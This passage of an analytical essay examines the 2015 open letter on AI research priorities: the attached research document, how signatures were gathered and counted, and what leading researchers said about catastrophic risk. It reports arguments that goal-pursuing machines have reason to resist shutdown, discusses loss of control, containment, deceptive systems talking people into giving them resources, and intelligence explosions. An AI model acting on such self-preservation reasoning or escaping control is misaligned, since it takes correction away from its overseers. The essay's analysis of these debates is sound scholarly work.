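The long-term part opens with an argument for doing such research at all. Some AI researchers hope to build systems that learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most mental tasks. If their chance of success "in the foreseeable future" is "non-negligible", the document argues, extra research is worthwhile now. This wording matters because the risk claim also depends on a "non-negligible" chance. The document adds that few people would argue "with great confidence" that the probability is negligible, given how such predictions have fared. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

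The probability in question is that of success in building superhuman AI. Catastrophe is a separate event, and the two are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(success) × P(catastrophe, given success),

where "catastrophe" means one that superhuman AI causes. The drafters gave reasons for thinking that the first factor on the right is not negligible and offered no estimate of the second. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has an even chance of arriving this century, and that it would then cause a catastrophe in one case out of 500 million, arrives at one in a billion. That is the imagined sceptic's figure, and it is compatible with every word of the passage.

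Even the claim about success is cautious. It begins with "if", so a reader can accept the reasoning and doubt the condition. The next step is only that "few would argue" against the possibility with great confidence. Someone who privately thinks superhuman AI is impossible may not be that confident, and so could still agree. The phrase "foreseeable future" has no date attached. The historical examples show only that distinguished scientists have wrongly ruled things out. AI researchers had also made predictions that failed, but those failures don't make a confident denial any safer, so the examples support the drafters' narrow point.

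The drafters then compared safety research to home insurance. A "modest investment" in insurance makes sense even if the chance of the home burning down is merely non-negligible, and they applied the same reasoning to research. This comparison is the closest the passage comes to the risk claim. A fire is a loss, but success in building superhuman AI would be good news if the machines behaved well. The analogy works only if success brings some chance of harm that research could reduce. A careful reader who accepted the analogy therefore accepted a non-negligible chance that superhuman AI would go wrong somehow.

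"Somehow" still covers far more than catastrophe. Systems that crash a stock market or misdirect a hospital's drugs would also fall short of "robust and beneficial", and avoiding such losses could justify a modest budget. The passage doesn't call for a large budget, which would require a higher probability or a greater loss.

### The 2008–09 panel

The AAAI panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired had, in effect, tested whether AI researchers could support such research while doubting the danger. Horvitz set up the panel while he was AAAI president. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, who discussed the subject by email and telephone before meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA experiments.

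The research document quotes the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but cuts the sentence short with an ellipsis. The full sentence, in Horvitz and Selman's (2009) interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, extends the scepticism to a "coming singularity" and to "large-scale loss of control" of AI systems. The omission matters because the quotation appears in the document's passage on control. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter quotation, and they did keep the part least convenient to anyone expecting an intelligence explosion. But someone who relied on the document would not have learned that the panel also doubted loss of control.

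In the interim report, the panel's subgroup on long-term concerns recommended telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to turn attention towards "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The same subgroup also favoured more research on complex systems, and some of its members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. This is close to accepting the research claim while rejecting the risk claim, though "low" may not mean "negligible". The panel had also already covered much of the short-term half of the 2015 document, including privacy, legal liability, malicious software and the handover of control between machines and people.

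Eight of the 25 panellists later appeared among the letter's prominent signatories: Margaret Boden, Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. They could sign it without retracting any of the panel's conclusions. Those conclusions did not necessarily match each signatory's own views, however. The panel included both McAllester, who was alarmed about self-improving machines, and Ng, one of the best-known sceptics, so its "overall" view must cover some disagreement.

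Opinions had also shifted by 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his San Juan talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear, which meant that older planning and reasoning techniques could use what the machines perceived. He wrote that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but that they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. The panel's scepticism therefore doesn't show what signers believed in 2015, though the change Selman described was mostly in views about the speed of progress.

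The document's other long quotation comes from Horvitz's plan for Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI, and it contains the document's only mention of a threat to humanity. It raises the possibility that people could "lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that don't act as humans wish. The document introduces the passage as describing "concerns over the possibility", not as a forecast. The version of the plan now on Stanford's site, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), is worded slightly differently and introduces the idea with "Some have speculated that". It lists loss of control as one of eighteen topics. Horvitz wrote that anxieties about it "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. He also expected that the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work would continue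 to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He was clearly asking for research on loss of control while leaving open whether the danger was real.

### Did signing the letter endorse the document?

The signatures arguably meant more than the letter's four paragraphs suggest. The research document treats loss of control as a proper subject of study. It cites *Superintelligence* six times, all in the long-term part, and at least four technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group that Yudkowsky co-founded. It also recommends work that would "extend or critique" MIRI's approaches. Many people in the field considered all this disreputable. An AI researcher who shared that view had good reason not to sign, so willingness to sign could be informative.

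In the version of the research document that *AI Magazine* printed in its Winter 2015 issue, the Future of Life Institute's drafters wrote that the letter had gathered nearly 7,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". They kept the phrase in February 2016 and raised the number to over 8,000. If they were right, thousands of people had backed a set of priorities that included research on the problem of machines resisting shutdown.

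The letter's wording doesn't imply that signatories endorsed every example in the attached document. The letter describes the document as giving "many examples" of useful research directions, and the document includes repeated warnings against treating its lists as exhaustive. Agreeing that a kind of research is worthwhile doesn't commit anyone to each example of it. A person can support medical research and still think that several projects in a funder's brochure are a waste of money. The Future of Life Institute's February 2016 version carries a note that it "gives examples of the type of research advocated by the Open Letter", which is a weaker and more accurate description than the article's sentence about signatures.

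More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, twelve days before the "last updated" date on the January document, so the earliest signers can't have read that exact version, though the changes may have been trivial. The drafters kept revising after that, and the article published in *AI Magazine* adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would suit oppressors or terrorists, as well as a closing defence against the charge of being "anti-AI". Most of the contents stayed the same, but nobody who signed in January 2015 could have endorsed "the research priorities outlined here" exactly as the magazine printed them.

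The letter's signers weren't asked to endorse *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer document from the same project written for people who might apply for grants. It shares much of its text with the attached document, so it is easy to assume that signers supported its additional material too. That material includes separate headings for containing an AI system through software, hardware and psychology, for detecting an "intent to deceive" and for forecasting an AI takeoff, the rapid jump in ability that Alexander had called a hard takeoff. It also includes acknowledgements that call *Superintelligence* "excellent and seminal".

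A signer who agreed with every sentence of the January document, though, would believe that a machine pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and would be unwilling to rule out superhuman AI. These are serious concessions to Bostrom, and anyone who makes them but still considers the danger negligible owes some explanation. The signer could have several reasons. They might expect companies to build narrow tools instead of machines that pursue goals of their own, or expect failures in weaker systems to give plenty of warning.

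The signer might also expect the research to work. The document describes work on corrigible systems as "tractable and useful", an encouraging view of the chances of solving the problem. Someone could believe that superhuman AI would be quite dangerous if nobody studied how to control it, but that researchers would study it because the need was obvious, making the remaining risk negligible. This person would have an excellent reason to sign and would still reject the risk claim as a prediction.

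## Who signed, and how signatures were collected

The letter attracted thousands of signatures, but the Future of Life Institute never published how many came from AI researchers. That number matters because thousands of signatures from AI researchers might show something about the field, even if one signature shows little about what a person believed.

### From 70 names to 11,251

The letter's first supporters came largely from the organisers' circle. It was "circulated at the conference" in San Juan, according to a participant's entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described the about 70 people who had signed by 11 January 2015 as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". That label was already too narrow, since the same announcement named Hawking and Musk.

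From then on, anyone could sign through an online form. Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, reported hundreds of signatures on 12 January. A day later Luntz (2015), in *Scientists and Engineers Warn Of The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence*, reported well over a thousand and noted that many signers had given no affiliation. By 18 January the total had passed 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. It was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine*'s Winter 2015 issue went to press and over 8,000 by February 2016. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's index of its petitions, *FLI Open Letters*, listed 11,251 signatures.

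More than a third of all the signatures therefore arrived in about a week, while the letter was in the news. Many of these signers probably learned of the letter from the press. Writing on IFLScience, a popular science site, Luntz described it as a call for caution so that machines "do not run beyond our control". The picture caption referred to preventing "terminators". Someone who signed after reading that may well have meant the signature as a warning. Press coverage could have brought in people who were more worried than the text required, but there is no reason to think many of them worked in AI.

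People who already cared about AI risk heard of the letter through their own channels. In *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether members should sign in large numbers or avoid looking like "a giant LW puppy jumping up and down while barking loudly". Another recognised very few names after the first few pages of the list, and so replied that signers from the forum would probably go unnoticed. A third was delighted that IFLScience had covered the letter, since almost 20 million people followed its Facebook page.

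### What the checks could establish

According to the Future of Life Institute's note on verification, every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. The institute marks some signatures as "verified" after an extra step, such as contacting the person or finding a public statement that they signed. The note describes current practice, and the checks may have been lighter in January 2015, because the institute's volunteers had thousands of names to handle in a week.

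An email check shows that someone with access to a working address confirmed the signature. The filters remove duplicate and automated entries, and a reviewer can catch an obvious joke. Direct contact can also rule out forgery. Forgery is less of a concern for the most famous signers, because journalists around the world published their names and they could easily have objected.

The checks described in the note don't cover a signer's occupation. Someone who had taken one online course could enter "AI researcher" on the form, and a professor of machine learning could leave the field blank. The checks also can't show whether signers had opened the attached research document or what they believed about catastrophe.

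The form for signing the letter was open to the public, and Gizmodo's reporter ended an article by inviting readers to sign. Many accounts nevertheless described everyone on the list as an expert. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported "more than 1000 technologists and researchers", and the University of Washington's news office wrote that its two professors had joined "hundreds of other researchers".

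### The 112 names in AI Magazine

The editor's note printed under the Future of Life Institute's letter in *AI Magazine* lists twenty occupations that signers gave for themselves. Computer scientists come first, and the others include journalists, artists, filmmakers, students, futurists and health-care professionals. "AI researcher" is not among the twenty, though many of the computer scientists and professors must have worked on AI. The editor adds that "many AAAI Fellows" signed, but doesn't specify how many. The AAAI gives that title to accomplished AI scientists, so the signers did include experts in the field.

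The note then prints 112 names, which allow a rough count. In the count below, each person belongs to the first group that fits:

1. Risk specialists are founders, staff and members, past or present, of the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI. Outside advisers to these bodies don't count.
2. AI researchers are other people who do or direct research in AI or a neighbouring part of computer science, including the founders and technical staff of AI companies.
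3. Other academics hold university posts in any other subject.
4. Business people and others are everyone else.

People are sorted by their descriptions in the magazine and their biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the guest list for the San Juan conference. Where these give only an employer, the person is sorted by their best-known work. The last column counts those who appear on the guest list or in the conference photograph.

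| Group | Signers named | Known guests in San Juan |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 64 | 28 |
| Risk specialists | 23 | 21 |
| Other academics | 12 | 8 |
| Business people and others | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 112 | 67 |

More than half of the named signers were AI researchers, many in senior positions. Besides the deep-learning pioneers and the president of the AAAI, they included Leslie Pack Kaelbling, who founded the field's leading machine-learning journal, and Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department. It was therefore wrong to dismiss the letter as the work of physicists and billionaires. As far as the records show, 36 of the 64 had not been in San Juan, so the friendly mood of that weekend can't explain why those 36 signed.

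The rule for AI researchers is broad enough to include Mustafa Suleyman and Scott Phoenix, who co-founded AI companies but were not known as scientists, and Vernor Vinge, a retired computer science professor better known for his novels. A stricter rule might exclude about a dozen people. Risk specialists are defined narrowly, by affiliation alone, so Russell, who helped draft the letter, counts as an AI researcher, as does Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had written the book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Reclassifying such people as risk specialists would leave fewer AI researchers whose signatures could provide new information.

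The signatures were also not independent. Twelve of the 64 AI researchers worked at least part-time for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and all three of DeepMind's founders were among them. Colleagues may sign because they share a view or because their boss has signed.

The 112 are also a poor sample of the whole list. Someone at the Future of Life Institute most likely arranged the names, putting the most impressive first, although the editor introduces them as the earliest signatories, "reproduced in order and as they signed". The magazine's list begins with 35 people who worked in AI, continues with investors and entrepreneurs, and has five MIRI researchers and managers in a row. Its first 85 names also match, in the same order, the "Prominent Signatories" on the institute's page. The next name on that page is Jen-Hsun Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who is missing from the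 magazine. The later thousands signed through a public form, and AI researchers probably made up a much smaller share of them.

### Were there thousands of AI researchers?

When Russell and Tegmark wrote in December 2015 that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed their agenda, the letter had between 7,000 and 8,000 signatures. The number of AI researchers among them depends on the share one assumes. If the 57% found among the named signers held for all 7,000, about 4,000 were AI researchers, and "thousands" was accurate. This estimate assumes that the named signers, who were at the front of the list, resembled the rest. For there to be 2,000 AI researchers, the lowest number that could fairly be called "thousands", they had to make up 29% of 7,000 signers or 25% of 8,000.

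The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), released that July, gives a better idea of the likely share of researchers among signers because it lists "AI/Robotics Researchers" separately from "Other Endorsers". The organisers had good reason to separate the two groups, since the letter makes a claim about what "most AI researchers" want.

Researchers' share of the signatures rose only from about 13% to 15% while the total grew by more than half. On 29 July, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others (about 13% researchers). A later copy of the letter from the Future of Life Institute (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others (15%). The number of researchers had reached 3,037 by 15 January 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). IT-Online,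 a South African news site, gives a still later count of 3,105 researchers and 17,701 others.

If researchers also made up 15% of the January letter's signers, about 1,050 of the first 7,000 worked in AI or robotics, and the full 11,251 would include only about 1,700. This is a rough guess, because the two letters drew different crowds. Russell and the AI professor Toby Walsh announced the weapons letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, which should have raised its share of researchers, but a ban on killer robots appeals to many people outside the field, which should have lowered it. The weapons figures also probably depend on what signers wrote about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), the page for that letter's list of signers, describes the same checks as the January letter's page, and none of them covers occupation.

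Nobody had counted how many AI researchers signed the letter. A thousand would be a large number for a letter on this subject in 2015, and two thousand is not impossible. Russell and Tegmark were speaking of two letters together when they said "thousands", which is almost certainly right because the weapons letter alone had close to 3,000. But those signatories had endorsed a weapons ban, not a research agenda.

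### The researchers who did not sign

The institute put its form on a public website, so it does not know how many AI researchers saw the letter and declined to sign. A survey organiser, by contrast, knows how many people received the questionnaire and can report what share replied. Interpreting even an exact count of the researchers who signed requires that missing number. A thousand signatures would show support from half of the researchers who read the letter if there were 2,000 of them, but from 2% if there were 50,000.

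The gap matters more when the question is about belief in catastrophe. Suppose *W* researchers who saw the letter were worried about catastrophe and a fraction *a* of them signed, while *U* were not worried and a fraction *b* of them signed. Then

researchers who signed = *W* × *a* + *U* × *b*.

The list could show, at most, how many people signed, not how many researchers were worried. Two invented cases, each with 10,000 researchers who saw the letter, show why. In the first, 1,000 are worried and 60% of them sign, along with 5% of the other 9,000, which makes 600 + 450 = 1,050 signatures. In the second, 5,000 are worried and 15% of them sign, along with 6% of the rest, which makes 750 + 300 = 1,050. The totals are the same, but five times as many researchers are worried in the second case.

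The fractions *a* and *b* could differ widely. Worried people had an obvious motive to sign a letter from an institute devoted to existential risk, and they were more likely to hear of it early. But an unworried researcher might have signed to show the public that the field was responsible, and a very worried one might have declined to sign because the text seemed too bland to be useful. Others presumably meant to sign and forgot.

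San Juan is the only place with something close to a full list of the people asked to sign. The guest list and the photograph together name at least 84 people, and 67 of them, or about 80%, are among the 112 signatories the magazine printed. That is a high rate, though the organisers had chosen whom to invite. The 17 missing names cast a little doubt on Conn's recollection that "essentially everyone" had signed by the end of the weekend. They include the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), who gave one of the opening talks. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, is also missing, but he may have had professional reasons for not signing. Any of the 17 could have signed later, since the magazine printed fewer than 2% of the names.

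For the same reason, the magazine's list can't show who refused to sign. It leaves out McAllester, who was worried, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep-learning pioneer who had long predicted superhuman AI. It also leaves out two prominent sceptics, Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Only the institute's full list could show whether any of them signed.

People still drew conclusions from missing names. One LessWrong commenter did not see the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the list and guessed that he "wants AI asap, and figures it's worth the risk". Kurzweil may have thought so, but he could equally have been too busy to sign.

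## What academic and industry AI leaders who signed said about catastrophic risk

Several of the letter's best-known signers spoke or wrote about the risk of an AI catastrophe between 2014 and 2017. These statements are better evidence of their beliefs than their signatures, because a person explaining a view can accept one of the three claims and reject another. The speakers are not a fair sample, because sceptical writers mostly quoted calm experts and Alexander collected worried ones. The balance between the two groups therefore depends largely on who selected them.

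### Signers who played down the danger

Bart Selman, who helped write the letter, told Popular Science in the week of its release that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". His reasons were technical. He expected machines to match people at particular abilities, such as recognising speech or images, within 10 or 20 years, but he was much less sure that they would become great programmers or mathematicians, because the computational obstacles "may actually be fundamental barriers". He also thought that newcomers who feared a sudden leap in machine intelligence didn't appreciate how much harder many AI problems become as they get larger.

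Suppose a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps to solve. Each extra part doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that used its intelligence to acquire more computing power might then gain very little from each round of improvement, and the supposed intelligence explosion would gradually stop.

This counts against an intelligence explosion more than against dangerous machines in general. The doubling applies to finding exact answers to the hardest problems, which people can't do either, and a machine could outdo people just by finding better approximations. Selman wanted research to ensure that systems with high-level goals don't achieve them "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate", which is how the vacuum cleaner in the research document fails. He accepted the research claim and one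 of the ideas behind Bostrom's scenario, but did not support the risk claim. The Popular Science writer added that Selman could not in good conscience rule out any future for the field.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sounded more dismissive. Marginal Revolution's May 2015 blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes him as calling the "popular dystopian vision of AI" wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He meant that intelligence alone would not give a computer goals and a will of its own. Alexander cited this remark as a misunderstanding of Bostrom.

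Etzioni was more open when he discussed Bostrom's work directly. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom, he conceded that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions. He had explored them decades earlier in a short paper and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He said much of the disagreement was about time scale. In his view, nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within ten years, but most computer scientists saw no reason why it shouldn't happen within a million. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, but he wanted to see evidence.

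A year or so later he told Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. He admired Bostrom's institute but disagreed with many of its conclusions. To show how far off such machines were, he had surveyed experts and offered $50,000 for a program that could pass part of an eighth-grade science test. More than 8,000 participants failed. He criticized Musk more harshly, calling him "irresponsible" and "disingenuous".

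In July 2017 Musk warned American state governors about AI, and Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected replies. Etzioni called Musk's talk of an existential threat "a distraction" from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons. But he asked for research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems and help keep them within human laws and values. He rejected the priority claim and accepted the research claim throughout. He doubted the risk claim for the coming decades and left it open for later. How doubtful he sounded depended a good deal on whether he was asked about Bostrom or Musk.

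Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney who signed the letter, told Discover that Musk was alarmist and that he was "not too worried" about superintelligence. Most of the leading researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He was also reassured by "a healthy research community" working to keep such machines from threatening humanity, and he expected it to have found the right safeguards in time.

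Walsh's view doesn't clearly support either side. In 2017 he said the problem did not need immediate attention, but his confidence depended on people already giving it attention. That community was much smaller in January 2015, when Conn thought relatively few AI researchers had considered safety at all, so his 2017 statement doesn't show that he was equally calm when he signed.

### LeCun, Bengio and Hinton

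Advocates often cited the three deep-learning pioneers together, as if their names carried one message. Their statements from these years differ considerably.

LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was the most outspoken sceptic of the three. In a Popular Science interview quoted by Marginal Revolution, he said that people who asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were mostly not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Slate Star Codex quotes him describing questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He still supported precautions, and wanted AI panels similar to the bioethics panels that biologists set up in the 1970s and 1980s, before genetic engineering was widely used. He agreed with Bengio that there was "quite a bit of time".

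LeCun gave his reason for optimism in a half-joking Facebook post that Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, copied onto his own website. LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely to happen" because it would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

LeCun's argument can be strong when the mistakes are independent. If a disaster needs five separate mistakes, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the mistakes may share a cause. A company racing a competitor might skip all five precautions for the same reason, and the chance of disaster would then be close to the chance of such a race. The argument assumes that engineers who are careless about one thing are still careful about most others. That is usually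 true of engineers who design cars, partly because they have had over a century of crashes to learn from.

LeCun told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenarios because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power or self-preservation. Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" in an exchange that the French site Parlons Futur reproduces. He argued that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody programs in an instinct to survive.

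Russell replied with the argument from the research document's passage on control. LeCun may have been speaking only of built-in drives, in which case the two men were partly discussing different things. Either way, he signed a letter with that document attached and went on telling the public that machines would lack a self-preservation instinct. His signature therefore doesn't show that he agreed with one of the document's main reasons for long-term research.

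Bengio told Knight (2016), in the interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. Asked about machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them, he replied that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said machines learned slowly, needed millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. Researchers still had to tell a system what was in each picture, which is not how people or animals learn, and he thought the field was "missing something big".

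When Knight suggested that it still mattered to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio said, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He then said he was more worried, in the foreseeable future, about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He endorsed a broad form of the research claim and rejected the priority claim. He didn't really address the risk claim, because the way engineers build AI "these days" does little to settle what machines will be like in 2060.

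In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) opened a discussion of the interview on the forum LessWrong by grouping Bengio with LeCun and Ng as sceptics of imminent, extinction-level AI. One commenter agreed that it was not imminent but thought the interview had skipped the question of extinction in the longer run. Krakovna replied to V_V that LeCun and Bengio believed advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of people thinking about its long-term safety. Her summary fits their published words well.

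David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, later added that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio had "moved on this issue", as had LeCun and Ng. Krueger was hoping for such a change and didn't say how far it went. If he was right, Bengio was less concerned when he signed the letter than he sounded a year later. His much greater alarm in later years is even weaker evidence of what he meant in January 2015.

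Hinton said the least about the subject and sounded the gloomiest. He and Bostrom had both spoken earlier in 2015 at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, which The New Yorker's reporter attended. After Bostrom's talk, an audience member objected that people would have to work with a highly adaptive AI, or even for it, and would not necessarily contain it. Bostrom answered that people tended to think either that the problem was "probably hopeless" or that it would solve itself, and he complained that both views implied nobody had to make an effort now.

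Later that day Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was "in the camp that is hopeless", probably alluding to Bostrom's remark. He thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, and Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones, though a baby can control its mother because biology has wired them that way.

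Hinton came closer to claiming a catastrophic risk than LeCun or Bengio did at the time. He thought that machines more intelligent than people might arrive after 2070, and he doubted that people could control them. The harm he named was oppression by governments, which might or might not amount to a catastrophe. He was also speaking informally at the end of a conference, and another scientist interrupted him.

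Hinton signed a letter asking for research on problems that included controlling superhuman AI, yet someone who thinks such control is hopeless has little reason to want more research on it. He may have signed because he supported the rest of the agenda, or he may have been less pessimistic than he sounded. The list of names did not show that LeCun thought disaster would take a series of absurd mistakes, while Hinton doubted that people could stay in control.

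### Two presidents of the main scientific society

Dietterich was president of the AAAI when he signed, and Horvitz had been president during the 2008–09 panel. On 26 January 2015, two weeks after the letter came out, they responded in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) to public figures who had spoken of a threat to humanity. They treated the fear as understandable, since new technologies also "generate new anxieties". The full statement described AI doomsday scenarios as "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

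Nine months later, Dietterich and Horvitz published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest computing society. They dropped the line about science fiction and wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate and address concerns" about losing control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". They may have changed their minds slightly, or chosen more careful words for a professional readership. The later wording is the better guide to their position because it gives both an estimate of the danger and a reason to study it anyway.

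Like Selman, they thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about how much computation learning and reasoning require, though they said systems that redesign themselves might still make "significant jumps". They also said that an autonomous system with access to large weapons systems, major financial markets or devices for synthesising biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This is relevant to the risk claim, which covers a catastrophe from any AI system, not only the kind in Bostrom's book.

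*Rise of Concerns About AI* explicitly gives more weight to five nearer-term problems: programming errors, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects on jobs and wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated misunderstood instructions with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, after which the car drives at 125 miles an hour. They considered many stories of runaway superintelligence to be variations on this old problem. They proposed building systems that work out what people intend and stop to ask when needed.

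That answer is sensible for cars but less reassuring for a system more capable than its makers, since people may not notice its misunderstanding until it is too late to correct. Dietterich and Horvitz rejected the priority claim, but they clearly still considered the risk an open question. They asked for "deeper study" of how superintelligence might lead to even a temporary loss of control, and for safety practices if that study found a significant risk.

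Writing alone, Dietterich set out his view of the intelligence explosion in more detail. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge, argued that it would not happen by accident. Somebody would have to build a system able to repeat four steps:

1. experiment on the world, because pure reasoning seldom adds to knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics;
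2. discover simplifying structures that get around the exponential cost of hard problems;
3. use those discoveries to design new algorithms and computing devices;
4. give the new devices the autonomy and resources to start the process again.

Dietterich thought that AI systems could already experiment and design, and that few engineers would claim to have found every shortcut. He saw danger only in systems giving their offspring autonomy and resources, and he knew of none that had done so. He expected most of the offspring to fail, as most new devices do. But with enough rounds of reproduction and variation, he wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

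Dietterich proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to its designs. He called this easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test a new device, and he dismissed the idea that a "devious" system would talk people into giving it more. But the proposal would work only if everyone showed the same restraint. Dietterich thought that rules on research into automated design would be hard to enforce, and a rule on how much autonomy to give the resulting systems might be no easier. He accepted that a dangerous process was possible and was fairly confident that people could prevent it.

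Dietterich focused on other worries in a short video that he and Horvitz made to accompany the October article. He asked whether a very small part of the population would control AI systems and take all the financial benefit. He thought the big technical challenge was making systems robust to "unknown unknowns", such as a patient with a disease that no doctor has seen before.

Horvitz's position seems to have changed little. In a 2011 interview, four years before the letter, he defended preparing for even a small chance of disaster. He doubted that his virtual receptionists could lead to anything that takes over the world, but he would not call the singularity ridiculous and admitted to "mixed feelings". He told The New Yorker that he had known I. J. Good, who used to call many of his own ideas "partly baked", and was struck that people outside the field now studied Good's paper on superintelligence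 like a Bible. He had set up the 2008–09 panel because he thought it useful to ask what could be done in advance, even for those who considered the scenarios "crazy or low-probability".

### Signers who thought the danger was real

On his website, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, Stuart Russell argued that AI was likely to succeed and that "unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits", and asked what people could do now to improve the odds. Neither he nor the research document estimated the danger from success. On Edge he wrote that increasingly capable systems with the wrong values could lead to problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems" if the machines were more capable than humans.

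Russell answered the objection that all this was centuries away by describing what followed Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, somewhat irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told The New Yorker that AI still needed breakthroughs but that they "can happen overnight". The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but a weaker guide to how much time people have, because engineers needed about ten more years to turn Szilard's idea into a bomb.

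Russell also came close to making the priority claim, at least for his own field. He pointed out that fusion researchers regard containing the reaction as one of their main problems, and he thought control and safety would inevitably become "central to AI as the field matures". But Russell had helped to draft the letter and advised both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, so the public learned nothing new from his signature.

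Murray Shanahan, who had sat on the superintelligence panel in San Juan, published a book called *The Technological Singularity* in the summer of 2015. According to the bookseller's description, once engineers had built human-level AI, the step to superintelligence "could be very rapid", and some superhuman systems "might go rogue". The description presents the singularity as "both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity". Publishers usually write these descriptions and tend to dramatize, so the exact words may not be Shanahan's, but he probably wouldn't have let them misstate his main argument. The description suggests that he saw a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't compare that risk with other problems.

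Andrew Davison's statement is weaker. He wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of a singularity very seriously since 2006, partly because of progress in his own field, computer vision. He believed that scientists and the public "should all be talking about" it, and called himself "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". This sounds uneasy and leans towards a claim of catastrophic risk, but he did not mention extinction and could have been expecting mass unemployment or political upheaval.

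Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who had also served on the 2008–09 panel, told The New Yorker that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge. He reasoned that if intelligence depends on a couple of dozen general mechanisms and not a million special tricks, researchers might not be missing much. Mitchell was talking about how soon machines might become intelligent, not how dangerous they might be, and someone who expected only good from them could have said the same.

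### Reasons to hide worry and reasons to sign without it

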